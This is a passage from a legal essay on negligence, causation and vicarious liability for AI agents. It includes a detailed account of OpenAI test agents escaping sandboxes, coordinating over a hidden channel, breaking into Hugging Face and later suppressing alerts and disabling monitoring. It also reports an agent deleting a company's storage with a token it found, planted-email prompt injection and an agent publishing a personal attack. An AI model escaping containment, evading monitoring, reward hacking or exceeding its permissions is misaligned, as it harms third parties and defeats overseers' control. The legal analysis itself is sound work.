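| Confirmation of irreversible acts | Doing something harmful that is hard to undo | All three |

Claimants choose which missing precaution to complain about, and they will choose a broad one because it allows a wider description of the foreseeable harm. But breach is usually harder to prove for a broad precaution. A developer has little excuse for leaving out a simple check for invoices that have already been paid, whereas the argument for requiring confirmation of every irreversible act depends on the sort of estimates that Hand's formula needs.

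This method works less well when the carelessness is general. If a developer released an agent with hardly any testing, the relevant risks are presumably all those that reasonable tests would have revealed. That list could be long, and the two sides' experts would disagree about what was on it. But it is shorter than a list of everything that might go wrong, because even good testing misses things.

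Zipursky (2009) suggests that the scope-of-the-risk standard may work best if negligence law is understood as relational, that is, as concerning what one person owes another. On that view, a court should also ask whom the developer was careless towards. The partner can't base its own claim on a missing spending limit, because that mainly endangers the firm's money. A missing review of outgoing email does endanger the partner, along with anyone else the firm writes about.

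Another way to decide how specifically the harm must be described is to look at the agent's tools, which already make much of it foreseeable. Before releasing the agent, a developer can list what might go wrong with each tool, such as a wrong payment, a lost file or a false email, without predicting any of the steps that would lead to it.

The list of kinds of harm also stays short as the number of possible sequences grows. If each of the agent's ten operations can do harm in three ways, there are 30 kinds of harm to consider but ten billion possible sequences of ten steps. An eleventh operation adds three kinds of harm and about 16 billion sequences. Letting the agent take more steps adds sequences but no new kinds of harm. The number of possible sequences is therefore a poor measure of how hard the kind of harm is to foresee.

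None of the leading cases describes harm in this way, since none concerned anything like a tool permission. But this description fits Lord Reid's idea of a known source of danger, and it gives Herbosch's argument a basis that doesn't depend on agents having narrow tasks. It also limits the influence of hindsight, because the list of permissions exists before anything goes wrong.

The method is hard to apply to tools that can do almost anything. Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's storage using a token it found, and nobody had deliberately given it that power. A developer could therefore argue that the deletion was outside any list of what the agent's tools could do. A better view is that anyone who lets an agent read files and run commands also gives it access to whatever the passwords or tokens in those files unlock, especially now that agents are known to use them. But this makes the list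 very long, which strengthens the developer's complaint that the test limits nothing.

### Harms that would still fall outside

Even with the middle descriptions, a careless developer would not be liable for harms that are coincidences. Suppose the developer left out a confirmation step, so a payment goes out at 9:00, minutes before a fault at the bank destroys the record of it and the money is lost. With the step in place, an employee would have approved the payment at 9:30, after the bank had fixed the fault, so leaving it out contributed to the loss. But the loss is a coincidence, because leaving out confirmations does not generally make payments more likely to be affected by a bank fault.

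Section 30 of the Restatement, which the Court of Appeals of Iowa quotes, excludes liability in such cases. The US Supreme Court put the same idea more generally in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), explaining that proximate cause excludes results better described as "mere fortuity". H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, part of an online casebook, reproduces the passage.

Harm from a danger that nobody suspected would also fall outside the developer's liability. Suppose the agent sends a customer an accurate, polite email, and an unknown defect in the customer's software makes the message wipe the whole inbox. The developer may have been careless to let the agent send email without review, but an employee who reviewed this message would have approved it. As with the cover in *Doughty*, somebody could have sent the email on purpose without being careless.

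The hardest cases are those in which a foreseeable loss leads to a different kind of harm. Suppose the client is a medical clinic, and the deleted records list its patients' allergies. A doctor who can't see the list prescribes the wrong drug, and a patient nearly dies. The loss of the records was foreseeable, but under *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* the patient must also show that bodily injury was foreseeable.

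If the developer sold the agent as a product for clinics, the patient could easily show that this kind of harm was foreseeable. If it sold a general office agent, it could reasonably argue that it foresaw lost data and money, but not allergic reactions. The patient's lawyer would reply that clinics also do office work, such as paying invoices, and would ask for the developer's customer list to see whether it included clinics.

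## Whether a later choice relieves the developer

Even if the client's loss was foreseeable, the developer can point to someone else's later decision. The firm gave the agent access to the shared drive. An employee may have switched off the confirmations, or a stranger may have sent the email that set off the deletion. In law, a superseding cause is a later event or choice that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability.

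Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third)* limits a defendant's liability to harm from the risks that made its conduct careless. Section 34 keeps that test when a force of nature or another person's independent act also helped cause the harm. A later choice therefore relieves the developer only if the risk of such a choice was not one of the reasons to take more care. In *Derdiarian*, the contractor should have put a better barrier around its work because cars sometimes leave the road. The driver who had skipped his epilepsy medication was careless too, but his car leaving the road was the kind of accident the barrier should have guarded against.

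Judges once had more reason to look for a superseding cause, because a defendant who was only slightly to blame might have to pay for everything. Most American states now use comparative fault, which lets juries divide responsibility by percentages. In *Barry v. Quality Steel Products* (2003), workers fell when roof brackets gave way, and the companies sued over the brackets blamed the workers' employer for not providing other protection. Connecticut's highest court decided to stop applying superseding cause to later acts that were merely careless. It kept the doctrine for unforeseeable crimes, other deliberate wrongs and forces of nature.

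### A firm that trusts its agent too much

Suppose the agent came with confirmations that any user can turn off, and the firm turned them off. The developer will argue that the firm caused the deletion. But developers know from figures like Anthropic's that users turn confirmations off, so a developer that relies on them as its main safeguard should expect many customers to do so.

Two New York cases about machinery suggest when a later choice might relieve the developer of liability. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, even in negligence, because the employer had substantially altered the product. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim proceed over a forklift whose overhead guard was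 designed to be removable. A setting that approves everything automatically looks like the removable guard. A firm that rewrote an open-source agent's code to remove its checks would be closer to the employer who cut the hole.

The developer may do better to argue that it did not breach its duty of care. If it left confirmations on by default, warned specifically about deletions and kept copies of deleted files for a while, it may have taken reasonable care. It would then not be liable, and the court would not need to decide whether the firm's choice was a superseding cause.

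Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that switching to an autonomous mode may count against a user who made an informed and specific choice, in proportion to the risk. But Yao thinks permission for an agent to send replies automatically should not extend to sending defamatory claims it has made up about a third party. The developer would need detailed warnings, limited permissions or a fresh check before the agent did anything like that.

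The firm's choice is most likely to shift the whole loss to the firm when it knew what was about to go wrong. If the agent deleted one client's folder on Monday, the firm restored its access on Tuesday, and the agent deleted another folder on Wednesday, a jury could reasonably hold the firm alone responsible for the second deletion. Ordinary carelessness, such as clicking through a warning or granting access to the whole drive to save time, is too predictable to shift the whole loss and usually only divides it.

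When the client sues, the firm's fault does not reduce the client's total recovery, because the client did nothing careless. Suppose the client loses $100,000 and the jury finds the developer 60% responsible and the firm 40%. In England, and for economic losses in California, the client can collect the full amount from either of them, and whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other. In states where each defendant owes only its own share, the developer pays $60,000 and the client has to get the rest from the firm. If the firm is insolvent, the client loses the $40,000 that it could have collected from the developer under the first rule.

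If the firm spends $40,000 restoring the files and can sue the developer for that in negligence, the firm's own carelessness reduces its claim.

| Firm's share of the fault | California or England | Texas, where a share above 50% bars the claim | Alabama, where any contributing fault bars it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 10% | $36,000 | $36,000 | Nothing |
| 40% | $24,000 | $24,000 | Nothing |
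| 60% | $16,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

A term in the firm's contract may leave it with less than any of these amounts.

Dividing responsibility by percentage suits cases involving agents because an agent's power to do harm usually comes from several companies. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to deal with a customer's complaint and expects a draft reply. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send without confirmation. If the reply discloses private information, the disclosure cannot be traced to any single instruction. The PocketOS deletion also involved several companies. PocketOS left a token in a file, Railway's system accepted the command without requiring a second step, and Cursor's guardrails did not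 stop it.

### An outsider who plants instructions

In another version of the invoice example, a stranger hides instructions in an email, and the agent reads them and deletes the client's records. The stranger acted deliberately and probably committed a crime. Courts have traditionally been more willing to treat a crime than a careless mistake as a superseding cause, but they make a broad exception. Under section 449 of the older *Restatement (Second)*, if the likelihood of the crime is one of the reasons the defendant's conduct was careless, the crime doesn't relieve the defendant of liability.

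In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a customer's house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief came in and stole jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable, since people lock doors to keep out thieves. In *Lamb v Camden* (1981), a council's contractors broke a water main and undermined a house, which then stood empty until squatters moved in and damaged it. The same court held that the council was not liable for the squatters' damage, although its judges gave different reasons. People take care of water mains to prevent floods and subsidence, not to keep out squatters.

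English judges have also asked for more than foreseeability. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), boys escaped from the custody of borstal officers and damaged a yacht. Lord Reid thought that the original wrongdoer remains liable only if the intervening human act was "very likely to happen". A developer could rely on that view where planted instructions are possible but rare.

An agent that reads strangers' email resembles the decorator's unlocked door more than the water main, because anyone can write to the firm's mailbox and Anthropic has acknowledged that no defence reliably stops planted instructions. If a developer should have limited what the agent could delete because a stranger might take control of it, the stranger's crime is part of the risk the developer should have guarded against, and blaming the stranger is a weak answer on its own. The client must still prove that a reasonable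 developer would have set a tighter limit.

A later person's choice is a stronger defense for the developer when the agent adds nothing to the danger. A thief who steals an employee's password can tell the agent to delete the files, but could also delete them by hand. Adding a confirmation step would make little difference, since the thief would confirm.

Courts also have to decide who pays the criminal's share, because the criminal may never be found. If a jury assigns 80% of a $100,000 loss to the unknown sender and 20% to the developer, and each party owes only its own share, the client recovers only $20,000 from the developer. Under section 14 of the Restatement's volume on apportionment, a defendant who is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong also owes the wrongdoer's share, so the developer would pay the full $100,000. Not all states follow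 that rule.

### The agent's own decision

With no careless firm or criminal to blame, the developer might argue that the agent itself made the decision, since no person chose to delete the records, but this argument would fail. An agent is not a legal person and can't own money, be sued or pay compensation. Its "decision" is the output of a program that the developer built or chose. If a court treated that output as somebody else's independent act, the client would have a claim against nobody. The argument would also fail under section 34. Like a brake manufacturer whose brakes fail, the developer can't call the agent's harmful act a superseding cause, because the risk of such an act is the very reason for the developer to take care with the agent.

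California bars defendants by statute from arguing that an AI acted autonomously. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Subdivision (c) preserves "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", as well as evidence of other people's comparative fault.

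The bill preserves these arguments in response to an objection from business groups. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify that defendants can still present such evidence. The analysis found no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully. It cites a failed attempt by Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions but still had to pay a passenger $812.02.

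| What a developer might argue about the deletion | Position under section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted the records on its own, so the developer is not responsible | Barred |
| A disk failure destroyed the records, not the agent | Open, as evidence on causation |
| No reasonable developer would have foreseen the loss of files | Open, as evidence on foreseeability |
| The firm ignored a warning and had no backups | Open, as evidence of comparative fault |
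| The agent's decision was so unforeseeable that it was a superseding cause | Unclear |

The last of these combines a barred argument with a permitted one. A court would probably reject it if the developer showed only that the agent had acted without instructions, and hear it if the developer had evidence that the kind of harm was unforeseeable. Section 1714.46 therefore bars very few arguments that could have won a developer's case. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right, because developers keep every foreseeability argument they have in negligence.

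Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has made a similar argument outside the courts. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked him about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. In remarks quoted in Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), Ferguson promised to keep resisting the idea that agents "have wills and desires of their own". He said that in many cases where companies had announced that an agent broke loose, audit trails showed that someone had told it to do what it did. He added that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

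Ferguson's hammer comparison is a good answer to a company that blames its software, but it doesn't settle which company should pay. A hammer is wielded by its user, so a developer could quote the remark against the firm using the agent. The comparison is also imperfect because no one told the invoice agent to delete the records. Brinsa notes that PocketOS's agent broke its written rules while staying within the access it had been given.

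Ferguson's earlier position was also fairly favourable to developers. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* recounts that Ferguson dissented in 2024 when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. He objected to punishing the maker of a multipurpose tool for what others might do with it. Brinsa reads his position as making the provider liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient would use the tool to break the law. But Ferguson's remarks in Austin have no legal force and concern the FTC's powers, not the client's claim.

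An agent's lack of legal personhood causes more trouble where the law requires intention. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that American hacking laws are poorly suited to agents because the main statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent could do what would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The client's claim avoids this gap because it is in negligence, which does not require intention.

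In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed a general way to close this gap. The law would hold AI systems to objective standards, such as whether conduct was reasonable, or treat them as intending the foreseeable results of their actions. The people and companies behind the system would be responsible for meeting those standards. Ayres and Balkin reason that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human worker with software. On that reasoning, an agent's conduct can be compared directly with an employee's.

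### Comparing the agent with an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The main limit is the scope of employment. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge said that a master is liable for an accident his servant causes on a detour while on the master's business, but not for one the servant causes while "on a frolic of his own".

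An employee is on a frolic only if he is pursuing a purpose of his own. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who leaked the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. An AI agent has no private life or grudges in the legal sense, so it's hard to say when it has stopped working for its user.

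The test in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) doesn't depend on motive. A Coast Guard ship was in a floating drydock in Brooklyn when a sailor came back drunk from shore leave and, for no apparent reason, turned the wheels that let water into the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks and the dock partly sank. The Second Circuit held the government liable, even though the sailor was hardly serving its purposes. Judge Henry Friendly wrote that a business cannot fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents that are "characteristic of its activities".

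Foreseeability means something different in *Bushey* than it does in negligence. It was enough that housing a crew beside a drydock brings a risk that one of them will damage it. Nobody had to predict that a sailor would turn those wheels, and the government had not been careless in failing to prevent it. Friendly also limited the test. The government would not have been liable if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, because that risk was no different from the risks everyone else in the city creates.

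Kolt gives reasons to doubt that such limits will carry over to AI agents. The traditional law of agency assumes that the agent is a person. It also relies on incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which Kolt warns may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. An employer can use a job description, a pay rise or the threat of dismissal to keep a clerk within the job. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It is unclear which methods that instruction allows, so a court could hardly decide whether the agent had acted outside the scope of its job.

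Yao tries to supply the missing boundary by looking at how the person and the system were working together when the harmful step occurred:

- Pure tool use: the person controls each step, as with a search engine. The ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- Collaborative planning: the person sets a goal and the agent works out the means, or the person carries out what the AI recommends. Where the agent chooses the means, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, whose methods are generally not the customer's responsibility.
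- Autonomous drift: the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Yao treats this as a frolic, which ends the user's responsibility and leaves the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

Yao would have courts classify a case by reading the log of instructions and tool calls. They would ask whether a person set an overall goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent did something irreversible or otherwise high-risk without confirmation. A missing confirmation can count against the developer or deployer, but isn't enough by itself to classify the act as drift.

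One of Yao's examples matches the insolvency email more closely than anything in *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. Its operator had reportedly let it write blog posts without reviewing them, and there is no suggestion that anyone tricked it. Yao classifies writing the attack as moving towards drift, although the operator had authorised blogging in general.

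The proposal's central comparison has a weakness. A careless human contractor is personally liable, and so is an employee on a frolic. An agent can't be, so Yao transfers the liability to the developer. That may be good policy, but it doesn't follow from the older doctrines, which don't make the contractor's trainer liable. Still, under the proposal, the further the agent strays from the user's goal, the more clearly the developer has to pay, which is the reverse of what a developer would hope for from the employee comparison.

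### The deleted records under each comparison

Suppose a human clerk at the firm is paying invoices, finds the drive full and deletes a client's folder to make room for a receipt. The clerk chose a bad way to do the job, so the deletion is within the scope of employment, and the firm is liable if the clerk was careless. Under Ayres and Balkin's proposed principle, the firm should not escape liability by using an AI agent instead.

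*Bushey* supports the same conclusion, because the loss of files is a characteristic risk of running an agent that can delete them. *Bushey*'s limit would exclude few of an agent's actions, since most of the harm an agent can do comes through tools that somebody gave it. The thief with the stolen password may be an exception, because the firm would face that risk without an agent.

Yao's answer depends on what the log shows about why the agent deleted the client's records. If the agent needed space to save a receipt, the deletion was a means of paying invoices, and the question is who should have required confirmation. If it had finished paying and began tidying the drive for no recorded reason, the deletion was drift, and the developer is strictly liable. The client loses the same records in either case. The log of tool calls should reliably show what the agent did, but the model's stated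 reasons may not be reliable, as with the explanation Crane obtained after the PocketOS deletion. A rule that depends on the agent's purpose therefore gives a lot of weight to some of the least reliable evidence.

The comparison also depends on who counts as the employer. The firm is the obvious candidate, and the developer looks more like an agency that supplies workers. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour board hired out a crane with its driver, who injured someone through careless driving. The hirer told the driver what to lift but had no power to tell him how to work the controls, and the House of Lords held that the board was still his employer. The firm likewise told the agent to pay invoices, while the developer's training and design largely determined how it paid them. But the firm also chose what the agent could access and could stop it at any time, so a court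 could plausibly hold either responsible. Since 2005, English courts have accepted that two employers can be vicariously liable for the same worker.

If the developer counted as an employer, the client would no longer have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. The client would only have to show that a careful clerk would have asked before deleting the folder, which is easy to prove. All five people left with losses in the earlier example could recover on that basis, however good the developer's testing was. Courts would have to extend vicarious liability to allow this, because it normally requires a wrong by an employee who could be sued, and an AI agent cannot be sued.

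## The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In autumn 2026 a nonprofit and California's attorney general separately sued OpenAI over agents that had broken into another company's computers. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC reporting that the nonprofit's case appears to be the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for harm done by agents acting on their own. But neither suit seeks damages for negligence, and the agents were taking part in an internal test, not working for a customer. The complaints contain only allegations, and neither case appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026.

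### The break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep their actions from affecting the outside world. It had switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing high-risk hacking, because it wanted to know the most the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks got out of their sandboxes and onto the internet, then looked for answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

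The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Most of the agents were running on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The nonprofit alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The technical report makes it possible to compare what the agents did with what OpenAI's staff noticed at the time.

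| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | One tried to get online to finish an impossible task; others began leaving each other notes | No reaction on record |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, one team saw the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal service | An alert led staff to the hacking test; they advised that it need not stop |
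| 4–5 July | Overloaded the same service until it failed | Found that agents had taken it over, and shut it down |
| 7 July | | Restarted the tests after making repairs |
| 8–10 July | Got online again and found login credentials for Hugging Face | No reaction on record |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No reaction on record |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led to an investigation, which linked the agents to Hugging Face |

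Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI writes that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that it made the connection the next day and informed Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion itself and had announced it on 16 July without naming OpenAI. On either account, OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until about a week after it ended.

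### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), based in New York, sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. It relies on California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. That law lets a computer's owner sue, but LASST doesn't own Hugging Face's servers. It therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice.

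LASST still has to show that it lost money or property itself. It alleges that its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators, other groups and the public about the incident instead of doing other work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, on condition that the organisation was pursuing its existing mission and had not spent the money on the lawsuit. OpenAI could dispute LASST's claimed loss without making any argument about agents.

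The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that hacking a website is an offence only if the person does it knowingly. A negligence claim, by contrast, can rest on constructive knowledge, meaning what the defendant should have known. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Willful blindness usually means believing that something is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation, which is much more culpable than carelessness.

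OpenAI's report supports part of LASST's case. By 5 July, some OpenAI staff knew that agents had gone online without permission and taken over an internal service. OpenAI says that leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' communications. That may not help OpenAI much, because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. But nothing in the report suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew before 20 July that the agents were inside Hugging Face.

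LASST also alleges that the agents acted knowingly. It cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found text in some agents' reasoning that described their conduct as unethical and outside their task. If a court counted that text as OpenAI's knowledge, the "knowingly" requirement would be easy to meet. Counting it that way would be a large step, since an agent isn't a legal person and its stated reasons may be unreliable. LASST also relies on section 1714.46, which bars the autonomy defence, but it would still have to prove OpenAI's knowledge.

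LASST has asked for its legal fees and for orders that would, among other things, forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. It is not seeking damages. Such an order might not cover a second incident that OpenAI again discovered too late, although after this case the company would find it harder to say it hadn't known what its agents might do. OpenAI said that the incident was serious but that the lawsuit is "completely without merit".

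### The attorney general's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in the same court on 16 November. His two main claims are that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards and by misleading the public about it. In California, a public nuisance is an unreasonable and substantial interference with a right that the public shares.

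Bonta alleges that the attack "was entirely foreseeable", Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. His reason is that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment", according to a press release quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

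Bonta also uses unpredictability, the usual defence, as evidence against OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI is well aware that its models "do not behave predictably" and can take destructive, deceptive and adversarial actions to complete a task. Owen's objection to calling the unexpected foreseeable would apply if Bonta had alleged only unpredictability, but the complaint also describes a particular kind of behaviour, and breaking into another company to get test answers is a fairly obvious example of it.

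Bonta may not have to prove foreseeability in the way a negligence claimant would. The deception claim depends mainly on whether OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to mislead people, and California law generally doesn't require proof that the company meant to deceive anyone. Knowledge matters more for the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

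OpenAI can reply that a break-in at one private company doesn't interfere with a public right. Bonta answers that the same practices endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. He relies on much more than the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and the complaint describes earlier cases involving RubyGems, which distributes software packages, the Wikimedia Foundation and a German site called DseWiki. Agents also took data from Australian government websites.

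He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the money it made from them, and pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. It would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI, if the court counts each of 80 losses of control, but $2.5 billion if it counts each of a million misled users.

The request for an order also makes evidence from after July relevant. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure can't show what OpenAI should have foreseen in July, but it could help a court decide whether it needs to prevent another incident. Fifteen other states had already asked the company to stop the testing until it could show that the work was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney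 General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### OpenAI's reply that every laboratory has the problem

OpenAI told Bonta that since July it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. In a statement that Smalley quotes, it also complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major laboratories have found.

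*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic had also left their test environments and breached other organisations by early August. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of problematic behaviour by agents, but that figure covers much more than break-ins, and many of the cases may turn out to be minor.

However, the reply mostly hurts OpenAI on foreseeability, because a reasonable developer would know about a problem that every major laboratory has identified. OpenAI's best answer would be that the statement dates from November and many of the disclosures came after July, partly because the Hugging Face incident made other companies look harder. A court would have to ask what the laboratories had identified before the tests restarted on 7 July.

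OpenAI's description of the event in July, however, suggests that it was hard to foresee. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also called it "unprecedented". In a post quoted in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he described it as the first autonomous agent cyberattack. If Hugging Face ever sued, OpenAI's lawyers would presumably read that post to the jury to argue that the attack was not foreseeable.

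An event can be unprecedented and still foreseeable, though. Nobody had seen hundreds of agents cooperate to break into a company, but people had long known that AI systems find unintended ways to score well on tests, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's account of the incident includes an example from about ten years ago, in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. That example alone wouldn't warn anyone about a break-in, but it comes much closer to a warning when combined with the facts that OpenAI had asked the agents to hack and that they had already escaped once.

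The reply helps OpenAI more on breach. If every careful laboratory had the same failures, perhaps no reasonable precaution would have prevented them. American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available safeguard. OpenAI would also have to show that other laboratories had done what it did, including restarting a test two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its systems.

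### If Hugging Face had sued in negligence

Hugging Face hasn't sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that there are "structural reasons" for this. Instead of suing, Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence. But the incident is better documented than almost any other involving agents, so it is useful for trying out the three negligence tests.

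Foreseeability would be easy to show. California judges assess it for whole categories of conduct, and a company that runs agents with instructions to hack can foresee harm to businesses whose systems are online. The main obstacle to finding a duty is that a court might treat Hugging Face's costs of investigating, replacing credentials and securing its servers as pure economic loss.

Hugging Face could answer that the agents damaged its property by changing what was on its servers. California's highest court made a similar argument harder in *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent thousands of emails to Intel's staff, and the court held that he had not trespassed on Intel's computers because the emails neither damaged them nor impaired how they worked. Taking administrator control of a server is much more intrusive than sending email, so Hugging Face would have a better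 case than Intel did, though not a certain one. The computer crime law expressly covers an owner's costs of checking its systems after an intrusion, but Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, which a negligence claim would not require.

The strongest evidence of breach of duty is what happened between 27 June and 7 July. Staff learned from the June alert that agents in the hacking test were communicating and moving through OpenAI's network, and from the July alert that agents had taken over a service. After that, nobody could reasonably have assumed that the sandboxes would contain the agents. These warnings matter far more than OpenAI's general statements over the years about AI and cyberattacks, because they concerned the same test and the same kind of misbehavior.

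The other incidents in the complaints may not have warned OpenAI before the July break-in. Agents attacked RubyGems in May, but Constantin lists that attack among several that came to light after July. An undiscovered attack could count as a warning only if a reasonable developer would have looked for it. The same applies to two episodes in May in which agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials. These involved the same victim, but OpenAI seems to have reconstructed them afterwards, and it has found no evidence linking the second to the July break-in. It is also unclear how many of the 80 losses of control happened before July, or how many of those OpenAI had noticed by then.

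Knowing about a danger doesn't prove carelessness, and OpenAI responded to the July alert by removing a login that many agents shared, blocking the weaknesses it knew about and restricting what agents could ask the service to do. The agents then got out through a different flaw, which the service's maker hadn't known about. OpenAI can argue that its repairs were reasonable and that nobody could have fixed a flaw that hadn't been found. It can also argue that testing without filters serves public safety, because a developer needs to know what a model can do before deciding how to restrict it.

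This is a good defence of switching off the filters, since blocking hacking would have defeated the purpose of the test. But it is a weak defence of not monitoring the agents. OpenAI could have used a monitor that reads the text an agent generates as it works and alerts a person if something looks wrong, without defeating that purpose. It already used such monitors for many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

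That estimate may overstate what the monitors would have caught. OpenAI made it with hindsight, about a system that it had improved since July, and the version available at the time might have missed the early signs. But Hugging Face wouldn't need to rely on the monitors alone, because OpenAI could have kept the tests paused until it understood how the agents had escaped. A few weeks' delay would have had some drawbacks, but as Lord Reid reasoned in the furnace oil case, a defendant needs a good reason not to act on a plainly real risk. On the published facts, Hugging Face would have a strong case on breach, probably centred on the decision to restart the tests.

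Scope of liability looks even easier to establish. The main reason to contain an agent that is trying to hack things is that it might hack someone else's systems, which is what happened. OpenAI might not have been able to predict which flaws the agents would find, how many would cooperate or which company they would choose. After *Hughes*, an English court would treat these as details of how the harm came about. An American jury applying the scope-of-the-risk test would very likely reach the same result. By using the word "entirely", Bonta therefore claims more than a negligence claimant would need to prove.

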